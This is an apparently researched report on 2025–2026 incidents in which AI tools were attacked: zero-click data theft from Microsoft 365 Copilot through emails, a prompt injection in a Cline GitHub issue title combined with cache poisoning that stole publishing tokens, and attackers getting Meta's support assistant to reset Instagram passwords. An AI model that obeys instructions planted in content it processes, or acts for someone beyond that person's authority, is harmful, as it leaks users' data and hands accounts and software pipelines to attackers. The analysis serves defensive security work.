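Copilot could leak the files because it had the employee's access and used it on behalf of someone who had none. This made it a confused deputy, a term that the NCSC's David C applied to language models in general. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

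The system's permissions worked correctly. The compiler was allowed to write to the directory, and the operating system could not detect that the file name came from a user who lacked that permission. The fix is to tie each request to the authority of the person who made it. A compiler that opens the statistics file with its own rights and the debugging file with the user's rights cannot be misused in this way.

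Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. Such programs are a common source of the same problem. Copilot's permissions worked correctly, in that it retrieved only documents the employee was entitled to read and showed its answer only to the employee. But Copilot used the employee's access to follow an instruction in an outsider's email. Aim Security calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

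The fix for the compiler is hard to apply to Copilot. A compiler receives the file name in a separate field, so a programmer can tell where it came from. The model's answer is a single piece of text shaped by both the employee's question and the outsider's email, and nothing in it marks which source led to which words. Ravia thinks defenders could detect the violation itself by looking for outside emails that refer to data beyond their own contents. Aim sold a product meant to do this, but Ravia gives no measurements of how well it worked.

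### Two severity scores

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for EchoLeak on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it 7.5 (high).

NIST and Microsoft both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. They also agree that the attack is simple, works over the internet, and requires no account or action by the victim, which gives an exploitability score of 3.9. They disagree about scope, meaning whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something under a different security authority. Microsoft decided that it did, while NIST decided that it did not. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker could alter some data. NIST's score is the sum of impact and exploitability, 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5. When the scope changes, the scoring rules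 use a different formula for impact and multiply the sum by 1.08, so Microsoft's score is 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9), or about 9.3.

Changing only NIST's scope rating would raise its score to 8.6, so most of the gap comes from scope. Scope is hard to judge for a confused deputy like Copilot. The flaw stayed inside one system if Copilot and the employee's files are counted together, but the attacker crossed from one system to another if Copilot is a separate program that acts for the employee. Neither score measures how often the attack would have succeeded, which would have depended on what employees asked Copilot.

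### More Copilot flaws in 2026

Researchers found several related flaws in Copilot the following year. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which, unlike EchoLeak, required the victim to click a specially made link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that look for suspicious domains were unlikely to catch it. The search text inside the link went to Copilot as a prompt. According to Varonis's own account, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an attacker could then extract emails, security codes and files.

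SearchLeak resembles both phishing and EchoLeak. The attacker has to get a person to click, but the person never enters a password, and Copilot carries out the remaining steps. The scores differed again, but this time Microsoft's was lower. ThreatCluster reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 and the US database gave it 7.5. One would expect this gap if only Microsoft had counted the click as an action by the victim.

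In August, Varonis described another chain of flaws, CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, it combined malicious links with false entries in the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations. Microsoft fixed these flaws on its servers too.

The closest successor came from the EchoLeak team, which by then belonged to Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more ways to steal data from Copilot without a click. Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary request, but the data left by a different route each time. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the routes as an image address, a link to a saved file and a piece of code. Microsoft's documentation described the environment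 in which Copilot runs code as cut off from outside connections, but the isolation failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

The image route is almost the same as in 2025. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the browser loaded an image whose address contained the stolen data, and that the request reached the attacker through Bing. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak. Microsoft had fixed the Teams route, but an approved domain could still pass data to an unapproved server.

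*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the Cato team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to say this, but its three working attacks reasonably support the claim. Ordinary code can permanently close a known route for leaking data, but finding every such route in a product as large as Microsoft 365 is much harder. The attacks also still started with an email that the model treated as instructions.

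Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak against a customer. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Cato reports no known victims of ReLeak, and Varonis showed SearchLeak only as a demonstration. This evidence is fairly good, because Microsoft runs the servers and can search its own records. It is not conclusive, because a victim of EchoLeak would have had little to report and the stolen data would have left through a Microsoft service that companies expect to see in their network traffic.

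*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) places such cases on a three-level scale: laboratory demonstrations, weaknesses observed in real and unmodified products, and confirmed attacks outside the laboratory. EchoLeak belongs at the second level. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only people known to have carried out the exploit were the researchers who reported it.

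## An issue title that led to a tampered release: Cline in 2026

On 17 February 2026, an unknown person published a tampered version of Cline, an open-source AI tool for writing software. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline's developers replaced it. The intruder probably stole the publishing secret by putting an instruction in the title of a bug report, which an AI agent read and followed. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack reached real users and put unwanted software on their computers.

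### How a build pipeline works

Programmers keep a project's source code in a repository, a shared folder that records every change. Cline's repository is on GitHub, a website where anyone with a free account can post an "issue" on a public project to report a bug or ask for a feature. A build pipeline automatically collects the outside packages the code relies on, combines everything into a finished program, tests it and uploads it to an online store for users. On GitHub, the pipeline consists of jobs that the developers describe in text files. Each job starts when an event occurs, such as a new issue or a set time of night, and runs on a temporary computer.

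Because that computer starts out empty, every job would have to download the same packages again. A cache avoids this by letting one job store a copy of the packages under a label, which later jobs can use to retrieve the copy.

The stores also have to check that an upload comes from the project. Cline published its command-line version on npm and its code editor extension on the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Each store accepted an upload if it came with a publishing token, an access token that lets its holder release new versions. Many computers install new versions automatically, and Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, so a thief with the right token could have run code on a very large number of machines.

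### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a job in which an AI agent triaged new issues by reading and answering them. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5. Within days, the security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw that could let a stranger use this job to reach the publishing tokens, which he describes in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026).

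The job ran whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, and it pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The agent could use a shell to run commands on the computer, so an attacker could write a title saying that the agent had to install a helper package before it could continue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the package's address could look like one of Cline's own because GitHub lets people reach a change in someone else's copy of a project through the original project's address. A package can contain a script that runs during installation, so the agent had no chance to inspect the attacker's code before it ran. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository and it worked every time, though he does not give the number of attempts.

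At this point the attacker still had fairly little access. The developers had limited the job to reading the code and writing on issues, and the only valuable secret it could reach directly was the key for using Claude. The publishing tokens belonged to a separate job that released a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. But the two jobs shared a cache, because on GitHub any job that runs on a project's main branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if it doesn't need to.

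The triage job could not overwrite or delete the cache entries that the nightly job would look for. However, GitHub normally allowed each project 10 GB of cache, and since 20 November 2025 it had removed the least recently used entries as soon as a project exceeded the limit, instead of once a day. The attacker's code could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine packages, then store tampered ones under the same label. Part of the label was a hash, a short code computed from the project's public list of packages, so the attacker could work it out. The hash did not depend on the contents of the stored packages, so the nightly job would accept the tampered ones, which would run the attacker's code in the same job as the tokens. Khan had already released a tool, Cacheract, to automate the cache attack.

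Cline protected its official releases better than its nightly ones. The job that built the official releases did not use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve them. Neither precaution helped against a stolen nightly token, which could also publish official releases. The two editor stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published both versions under the same publisher. npm can limit a token to a single package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

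### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, through GitHub and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed a final time on 7 February. Nobody acted on the report, and he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and began to replace its tokens.

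According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers meant to delete the exposed npm token but deleted a different one. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline that still worked. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

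At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the npm package. Apart from the version number, the only change was a line that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that Van hamme and colleagues used in their example. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. According to its advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline deprecated the tampered version seven minutes later.

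The download figure comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). A report listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's usual npm traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week. That would be about 4,300 downloads in eight hours (90,000 × 8/168), so people and programs probably kept installing Cline at the normal rate. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports the figure as "roughly 4,000 developer systems", which may be too high because build pipelines also download packages and one machine can download the same package twice.

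Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, flagged the release after 14 minutes. A user account had uploaded it by hand, and it lacked the signed record that links a package to its source code. According to Likhith, all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had used a newer method in which npm verifies the project's pipeline without a stored token. If so, official releases no longer needed the token that was stolen. Cline has since made the newer method the only way to publish the package.

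The advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also calls the overall impact low. Cline says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent, because it can run commands and read files with the user's rights, and cites a serious flaw in its older versions. But that flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the tampered package requested the latest version, so copies installed in mid-February should not have had it. The low rating seems fair for the harm done, but an attacker could have used the same token to send password-stealing malware to the same users.

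### What is known about the intruder

Someone published the package without permission, using a genuine token, but how they got the token is less certain. The advisory does not explain it. Cline's post-mortem presents the incident as an example of the danger of agents with broad access to tools, but describes the route through the issue title only as something an attacker "could" do. Khan had noticed unusual failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched a trace Cacheract leaves when it malfunctions. He thought the triage job was the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it.

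In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) uses a public archive of GitHub activity to fill in much of what was missing. On 28 January, an account whose name resembled that of an official GitHub account opened an issue on Cline's repository, with a title that contained an instruction for the agent to install a package. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more issues until 31 January, the day of the first suspicious failure. The wording followed that of Khan's own tests, which he had run in a public copy of the repository.

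The intruder therefore did not need Khan's article, which came out twelve days after that issue. Snyk writes that someone exploited the flaw eight days after the article, but Cline had removed the triage job by then. If the token came through that job, it was stolen before the removal and used later. Khan had sent Cline a private report 27 days before the issue appeared.

Some of the chain, including the initial access vector, is still inferred. The package named in the title fetched a second script, which the account later deleted and Bargury could not recover. Neither Bargury's report nor Cline's post-mortem includes a log of the agent running the command or of the token being taken from the nightly job. But the copied wording, the timing and the trace of Cacheract all point to the same route, which makes it by far the most likely explanation.

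Bargury also concludes that the intruder was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward from the company. The package did little harm, and a day before the Cline issue the same account had probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such hunters. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. A bounty hunter would normally report a working token rather than use it to publish a package, and the person who used the token may not be the person who stole it.

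### The same title in a shell command

At New Relic, the account had tried an older attack. It created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) whose name contained a shell command, and the pipeline inserted branch names into its own commands. Issue titles can cause the same problem, even in a triage job that contains no AI. Suppose the job uses a shell command to write each new title to a log. GitHub inserts the title into that command before the shell reads the line. Because certain punctuation marks end one shell command and begin another, a title with the right punctuation can add a command, which the shell will run.

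This is the same flaw as SQL injection, but in a shell instead of a database, and the fix works like a parameterised query. The job stores the title in an environment variable, which is a named value kept outside the command. The command refers to that name inside quotation marks, so punctuation in the title has no effect on the command. VPN Central's *Hackerbot-Claw Bot Attacks* recommends environment variables for this reason.

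Many projects still make the mistake. InfoQ (2026) reports that in February 2026 an automated account called hackerbot-claw ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* attributes successes to conventional flaws, including commands hidden in file and branch names. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a later wave of at least 83 posts on 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. Investigators found evidence in two cases that the hidden commands had run.

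Correct quoting would not have protected Cline, because the title went into a prompt and the agent then composed a valid installation command and passed it to the shell. Removing suspicious punctuation would not have helped either, since the instruction was in ordinary English. Snyk advises developers never to paste titles directly into prompts and compares the practice to building SQL commands out of pasted text. But a triage agent has to read the title, and fetching it with a tool would add the same words to the model's context.

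The agent also gave attackers more places to put malicious text. The shell flaw exists only where a programmer has inserted outside text into a command, and a reviewer can search the job's file for those places. An agent with shell access may act on anything it reads, and Cline's could read web pages as well as issues. Cline now says that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

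A model sometimes refuses malicious instructions, so that claim is slightly too strong. Hackerbot-claw also tried to take over a Claude-based code review agent by replacing its instruction file. According to Pillar Security, the agent detected this and refused within 82 seconds. A shell does not check an unquoted title for malicious commands, so the older flaw is more reliable for an attacker who finds it. But an attacker whose first issue fails can open another.

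### One learned link in a conventional chain

Khan writes that "the individual components of this attack are not new" and that the danger came from combining them. The table distinguishes the one step that depended on a learned component from the steps that would have been the same without one.

| Link | Kind | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the triage job | Conventional | Running it only for trusted users |
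| The model treated the title as an instruction | Learned | No certain fix |
| The agent could run shell commands | Conventional | Withholding the shell |
| Junk could push genuine packages out of the cache | Conventional | Keeping the triage job out of the shared cache |
| The nightly job trusted the shared cache | Conventional | Downloading packages afresh for each release |
| Nightly tokens worked for official releases | Conventional | Separate packages and publisher names |
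| Cline deleted the wrong npm token | Conventional | Testing that the old token no longer worked |

On the most likely account, the attacker got in through the agent that sorted Cline's issues. If Cline had sorted them with written rules and correct quoting instead, the title of 28 January might have been given the wrong label, but it could not have installed anything. The cache and the tokens would have been just as exposed to anyone who found another way to run code in the pipeline.

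Suppose that Cline had kept the agent and the intruder had still deceived it with the issue title, but one of the later weaknesses had been absent. If the nightly job had not used the cache, the intruder could have stolen the key for Claude and perhaps run up a bill, but would have needed another way to get the tokens. If Cline had used separate tokens for its nightly test versions, a theft would have endangered only the people who installed those versions. Deleting the right npm token on 9 February would have prevented the release of 17 February, although a thief who had held the token since the start of the month could have used it before it was deleted.

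This supports Khan's view in one respect. Someone reviewing the triage job alone would have seen limited permissions and a single key at risk, and could reasonably have thought it safe enough. Only a reviewer who also knew how GitHub shares its cache and what the nightly tokens could do could have seen the danger. Snyk notes that a scanner for prompt injection will not detect a poisoned cache, and that conventional pipeline security advice does not cover attacks written in plain language.

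Chains of this kind predate agents. In December 2024, attackers abused a badly configured job at the AI company Ultralytics to run code in its pipeline and publish malicious packages, without having to deceive a model. Snyk says that the Cline attack has the same structure, with natural language as the entry point. Khan goes a little further and says that agents open pipelines that attackers could previously reach only by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or using a "traditional" pipeline attack. That last category must include attacks through issue titles, which could already run commands wherever a job pasted them into a shell. The Cline attack was new because a stranger's issue title could run commands without that mistake in the job.

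Cline has removed its triage agents and says that any future automation will be read-only, with no shell access. That restriction would have stopped the installation command, but read access can also expose secrets. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the file-reading tool in the same Claude Code product could open a system file containing the job's Anthropic key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

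## An AI support tool that sent reset links to strangers: Instagram in 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool to send password resets to their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, later reported that they may have entered up to 20,225 accounts. The attackers typed their instructions into the support chat, as any customer would, whereas in EchoLeak and the Cline attack the outsider's instruction reached the model inside material it was processing for someone else.

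### What the tool could do

When someone forgets a password, a website normally emails a reset link to the address on file and treats access to that mailbox as proof that the person owns the account. An owner who has also lost access to the mailbox has to prove ownership another way. On Instagram this could take weeks, according to a blog quoted by the security news site Krebs on Security (2026).

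Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It had also changed account recovery to recognise a user's usual devices and locations, and to offer an optional selfie video to prove identity. Meta (2026) launched the assistant widely in March, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, at first only on Facebook. But Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of either service, starting with "select cases" in the US and Canada. These people had not logged in, so Meta did not yet know who they were.

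The launch post also described a separate AI system that had stopped an account takeover in early tests after detecting a login from a new location, followed by a password change and profile edits.

### What the attackers asked for

The attackers first used a VPN, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta's support system treated location as a sign that a request was authorised.

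The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describes the remaining steps, which one attacker recorded on video. The attacker opened a support chat and asked the assistant to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker typed it into the chat. A password reset button then appeared. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

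The code proved only that the attacker could read the new mailbox. It would have been evidence of account ownership if Meta had already known that the mailbox belonged to the account's owner, but the attacker had supplied the address a moment earlier.

The request was short. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes one that began "Just link my new email address", gave the username and the address, and ended with a thank-you. In some cases Instagram apparently asked for more proof. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) says attackers then made fake videos of the account owners from pictures on Instagram.

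The victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, whose account briefly showed pro-Iranian images. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. According to Krebs on Security, the people behind one video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Press reports also list the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account among the victims. Meta confirmed that the account had been hacked but disputed that the attackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

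### Meta's count

Meta reported the incident to state attorneys general on 5 June. Its Maine filing gives a total of 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. Gizmodo reports from the same filing that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. That averages about 450 accounts a day (20,225 ÷ 45), but the rate probably rose towards the end, because instructions for the attack spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May.

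Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), in the version sent to Nebraska, counts users whose password had been reset through the tool, whose account an outsider had probably entered, and who did not have two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof at login, usually a code from a phone. Meta calls its count an upper bound because the real owner may have used the reset in some cases.

The New York Times saw internal Meta documents with a larger figure. The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), which carried the story, reports that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and that attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The two sets of figures are consistent if 34,000 is the number of accounts whose passwords the attackers reset, which is how GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords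 for 34,000 Accounts* summarises the story. About 14,000 owners would then have had their password changed without anyone getting into the account. The number of changed usernames is a rough minimum for the number of accounts taken over, since an attacker had to control an account to rename it.

The starting date is less certain than the filing suggests. GigaLaw's summary says a group of hackers found the bug in March, and Quartz, citing 404 Media, reports that people discussed the flaw on Telegram that month. The hackers may have known about it for weeks before using it much, or Meta may have missed the earliest cases.

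### A persuaded model or a missing check

Most press accounts say that the attackers tricked the chatbot or talked it into helping them. Meta disputes this in its notice, saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blaming "a bug in a separate code path". That code should have compared the email address supplied in the chat with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed. Instead, the system sent the reset link to the new address.

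If the press accounts are right, the model had to determine whether a request came from the account's owner, and it did this poorly. An attack's success would then depend on how the request was worded, and some attempts would fail. Meta could train the model to refuse doubtful requests more often, which would lower the attack success rate but probably not to zero.

If Meta is right, the model only recorded the request and passed it on, and the flaw was a conventional bug behind a chatbot. The attack would have worked with any wording, or through an ordinary web form with fields for a username and an email address.

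The published request fits Meta's explanation better. It contains no invented story and no attempt to override the model's instructions, so little in it could have persuaded anyone. Meta's plan to repair the code that checks email addresses also fits. But Meta has published neither that code nor the model's instructions, and because it is replacing support staff with AI, it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the AI. Sending the tool many differently worded requests, including some absurd ones, could have settled the question. If all of them had worked, the model's judgement could not have mattered. No such test has appeared, and as of early December 2026 no regulator or court had published a finding on the cause, so Meta's notice is still the only first-hand account.

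A deterministic check after the model would have stopped the attack on either account. Suppose the address on file is owner@example.com and the attacker supplies thief@example.com. The code compares the two, finds a difference and sends nothing, whether or not the model judged the request legitimate. In a simpler design, the model would pass on only the username and the code would look up the address, so a reset link could never go to an address taken from the chat.

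This exact-match check would block everyone who had lost their old mailbox, and the tool may have been meant to help those people too. The blog that Krebs on Security quotes assumed that it was, and Meta's product page for the assistant lists changing contact information among its functions. These users would need to prove their identity another way, for example by using a device that Meta already associates with the account. Meta could also write to the old address and wait a few days before making the change, so that the real owner had time to object. A selfie video would be a weaker safeguard if the reports of fake videos are correct.

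### Whether this was prompt injection

An early report, The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), called the attack prompt injection in its headline, but Willison (2026) thought it "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. The attackers misrepresented their identity. Their text did act as an instruction, but a support chat is supposed to take instructions from the person using it. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot was working for the employee and should not have followed instructions in a stranger's email.

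The label matters because it suggests a defence. A filter for prompt injection looks for suspicious text, and this request contained none. An owner with a new email address might have typed the same words, so no filter that reads only the message could distinguish the owner from the thief.

Malwarebytes relays a report of a later variant that would fit the label better. Attackers reportedly used a modified copy of the Instagram app to send the assistant hidden characters meant to manipulate the model. If the report is true, correctly comparing email addresses would stop that attack too.

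### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Early reports, including The CyberSec Guru's headline and Quartz's summary, said that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication. However, the steps Quartz describes show only that the attacker did not need the victim's mailbox. Meta says that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said the same. They had little reason to understate what their method could do, so their agreement gives Meta's account some support.

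The gap between 34,000 affected accounts and 20,000 breached ones also suggests that two-factor authentication kept many attackers out. Some of the confusion may come from owners who had it turned on and found their password changed. They may have reasonably concluded that someone had broken in, even if the attacker never got past the request for a code.

Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, reported a case that is harder to explain this way. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, she said she lost a secondary account with a four-letter username despite having two-factor authentication. Meta's total can neither confirm nor refute her report, because it excludes every account that had two-factor authentication. The evidence favours Meta's explanation for the great majority of cases, but it does not rule out a few exceptions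 or a second method of attack.

### Reports of takeovers after the fix

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that on Tuesday more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. According to Android Authority, one of these channels claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app, so attackers could still reach the assistant by using a script to send requests to Meta's servers.

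According to Meta's notice, on the day the company identified the attack, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from the live system and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. Just hiding a button would have been a poor repair, because the server would still have accepted the same request from anyone who knew how to send it.

Some of the later reports may have had other causes. Stone warned that Meta's own clean-up would send some users password reset notices and ask others security questions, which could look like a new attack. Other owners may not have noticed an earlier theft until Tuesday. The Telegram channels were advertising stolen usernames, and their members might have exaggerated what they could still do. Unless Meta's clean-up changed the password, these causes don't explain Wong's statement that the password to a primary account changed again after the announced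 fix. So some takeovers may have continued for a day or two, although nobody has published evidence that they used the same flaw.

### The power to start a reset

Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy, and the term fits, though for a different reason than it fitted Copilot. Copilot had identified the employee it was working for but mistakenly acted for an outsider as well. The Instagram tool acted for only one person, without establishing who that person was. It could reset the password of any account, and did so for anyone who named the account.

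For such cases, David C recommends giving the model no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A locked-out person who has not proved their identity has the privileges of a stranger. Any stranger can ask Instagram to send a reset link to the address on file, which is harmless because the link goes to the owner. Under this rule, the model could not have sent the link to another address, even if someone had deceived it. CaMeL, a design that enforces limits on a model with ordinary code, applies a similar principle to agents more generally.

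A more suspicious model would have been a poor substitute because it would have refused some owners as well as some attackers, since both would have given it the same information. Willison advised against support bots that allow "one-shot account takeovers", in which a single conversation is enough to gain control of an account. That advice would apply equally to a human support desk. In 2023, the help desk that served Clorox gave a caller passwords without verifying the caller's identity, a check that The Next Web says a human agent would have made in Instagram's case. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, thinks chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick.

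A caller who deceives one human support clerk has to start again with the next. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) points out that the AI tool worked around the clock and could make the same mistake for anyone who knew what to ask.

According to the same article, Meta paused only the password recovery experiment and kept the rest of its AI support running. Meta said in its notice that it would review similar recovery tools on its other services. The assistant's other powers need the same review. Instagram can send login codes by text message, so an assistant that changed a phone number for a stranger could also defeat two-factor authentication on accounts that use those codes.

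## A human help desk that gave passwords to a caller: Clorox in 2023

On 11 August 2023, someone phoned the IT help desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, and asked for a password. Clorox says the desk gave it out without checking who was calling, and that the attack that followed halted its manufacturing. People at Cognizant, a large IT services company, ran the desk, so the case shows how an attack like the one on Instagram's support tool works without a model. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, and most of what the public knows about the calls comes from Clorox's complaint.

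### The calls

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* goes through the complaint call by call. The caller posed as a Clorox employee and asked for a new password for Okta, the service staff use to sign in to their work programs. The agent first asked the caller to connect to Clorox's internal network. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes the caller's reply from one of the transcripts: "I don't have a password, so I can't connect." The agent offered to provide one and then reset both passwords.

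The caller then said that Microsoft's two-factor authentication was not working, and the agent reset that too. After such a reset, the next person who logs in can normally register their own phone, so a stolen password is enough to get into the account.

The caller phoned twice more that day and had the Microsoft and Okta credentials reset again. The desk also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes, so the codes would go to the attacker, as in the Instagram case.

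Once inside, the intruder gathered information about Clorox and chose a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the intruder got the help desk to reset that employee's second authentication factors also. The employee's account had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but had to take nearly all its systems offline and process orders by hand.

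### The steps that the desk allegedly skipped

Since January 2023, Clorox had instructed agents to send callers to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's username and the name of the caller's manager. After any reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager. The complaint says the desk did none of this for the first employee.

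MyID was probably the strongest of these steps, though The Record doesn't explain how it verified people. A prepared caller could have passed the fallback questions, since a manager's name is often on a networking site and usernames tend to follow a pattern. The emails would have arrived too late to prevent the reset, but the real employee might have read one and raised the alarm before the intruder got to the second account.

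The agents could skip MyID because they could also reset a password by hand. The rule was only an instruction, and the software did not stop an agent who ignored it.

### What Clorox claims and what a court has decided

Clorox puts its total damages at $380 million and is also asking for punitive damages. It says it spent $49 million on repairs and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in business. Its sales volume fell by 6% in the six months after the attack, and it has since recovered $100 million from insurers.

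Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own defences "inept". In its statement, Cognizant did not deny that the calls happened as the transcripts show, and Clorox says it has recordings. The main dispute seems to be about who should pay for the damage that followed. A court could accept the transcripts in full and still decide that Cognizant owes much less than $380 million, because the state of Clorox's network affected how far the intruder got. Clorox blames Cognizant for part of that too, alleging "inexplicable" delays in shutting down the affected accounts and reinstalling security tools, according to CPO Magazine.

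TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists four claims: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed the intentional misrepresentation claim and let most of the suit continue. The ruling did not decide whether the remaining claims were true. As of early December 2026, there was no published finding on what the agents did or what it cost.

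Press reports attribute the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose group of criminals known for impersonating employees, but The Record says no group has taken credit. CPO Magazine and TechRadar call it a ransomware attack, in which intruders lock up data and demand payment, though Clorox has never confirmed this, according to The Record.

### Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in 2025

Two British retailers lost control of accounts to impersonators within about a week of each other in April 2025. Both described the attacks to Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee that July (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer (M&S), said the intruders first got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" that involved a third party. He said they appeared as a particular person "with their details" rather than simply asking for a new password. M&S noticed them two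 days later. About 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and Norman pointed out that an attacker needed to succeed with only one of them.

He estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) suggests that this was about right. Adjusted profit fell by £209.7 million, and would have fallen by about £310 million without a £100 million insurance payment, though other things also affected the year's trading. M&S also recorded £131.3 million of incident-related costs, which adjusted profit excludes.

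The Co-op's case is more informative about identity checks, because there the impersonator passed one. Rob Elsey, its chief digital and information officer, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attacker successfully answered several security questions and got a colleague's account reset. About an hour later the attacker began to misuse the account, and the Co-op's systems raised an alert within minutes. The attackers still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth. But the Co-op says that it prevented any ransomware and that its shops, payments and online business kept running, partly because they were on separate parts of the network.

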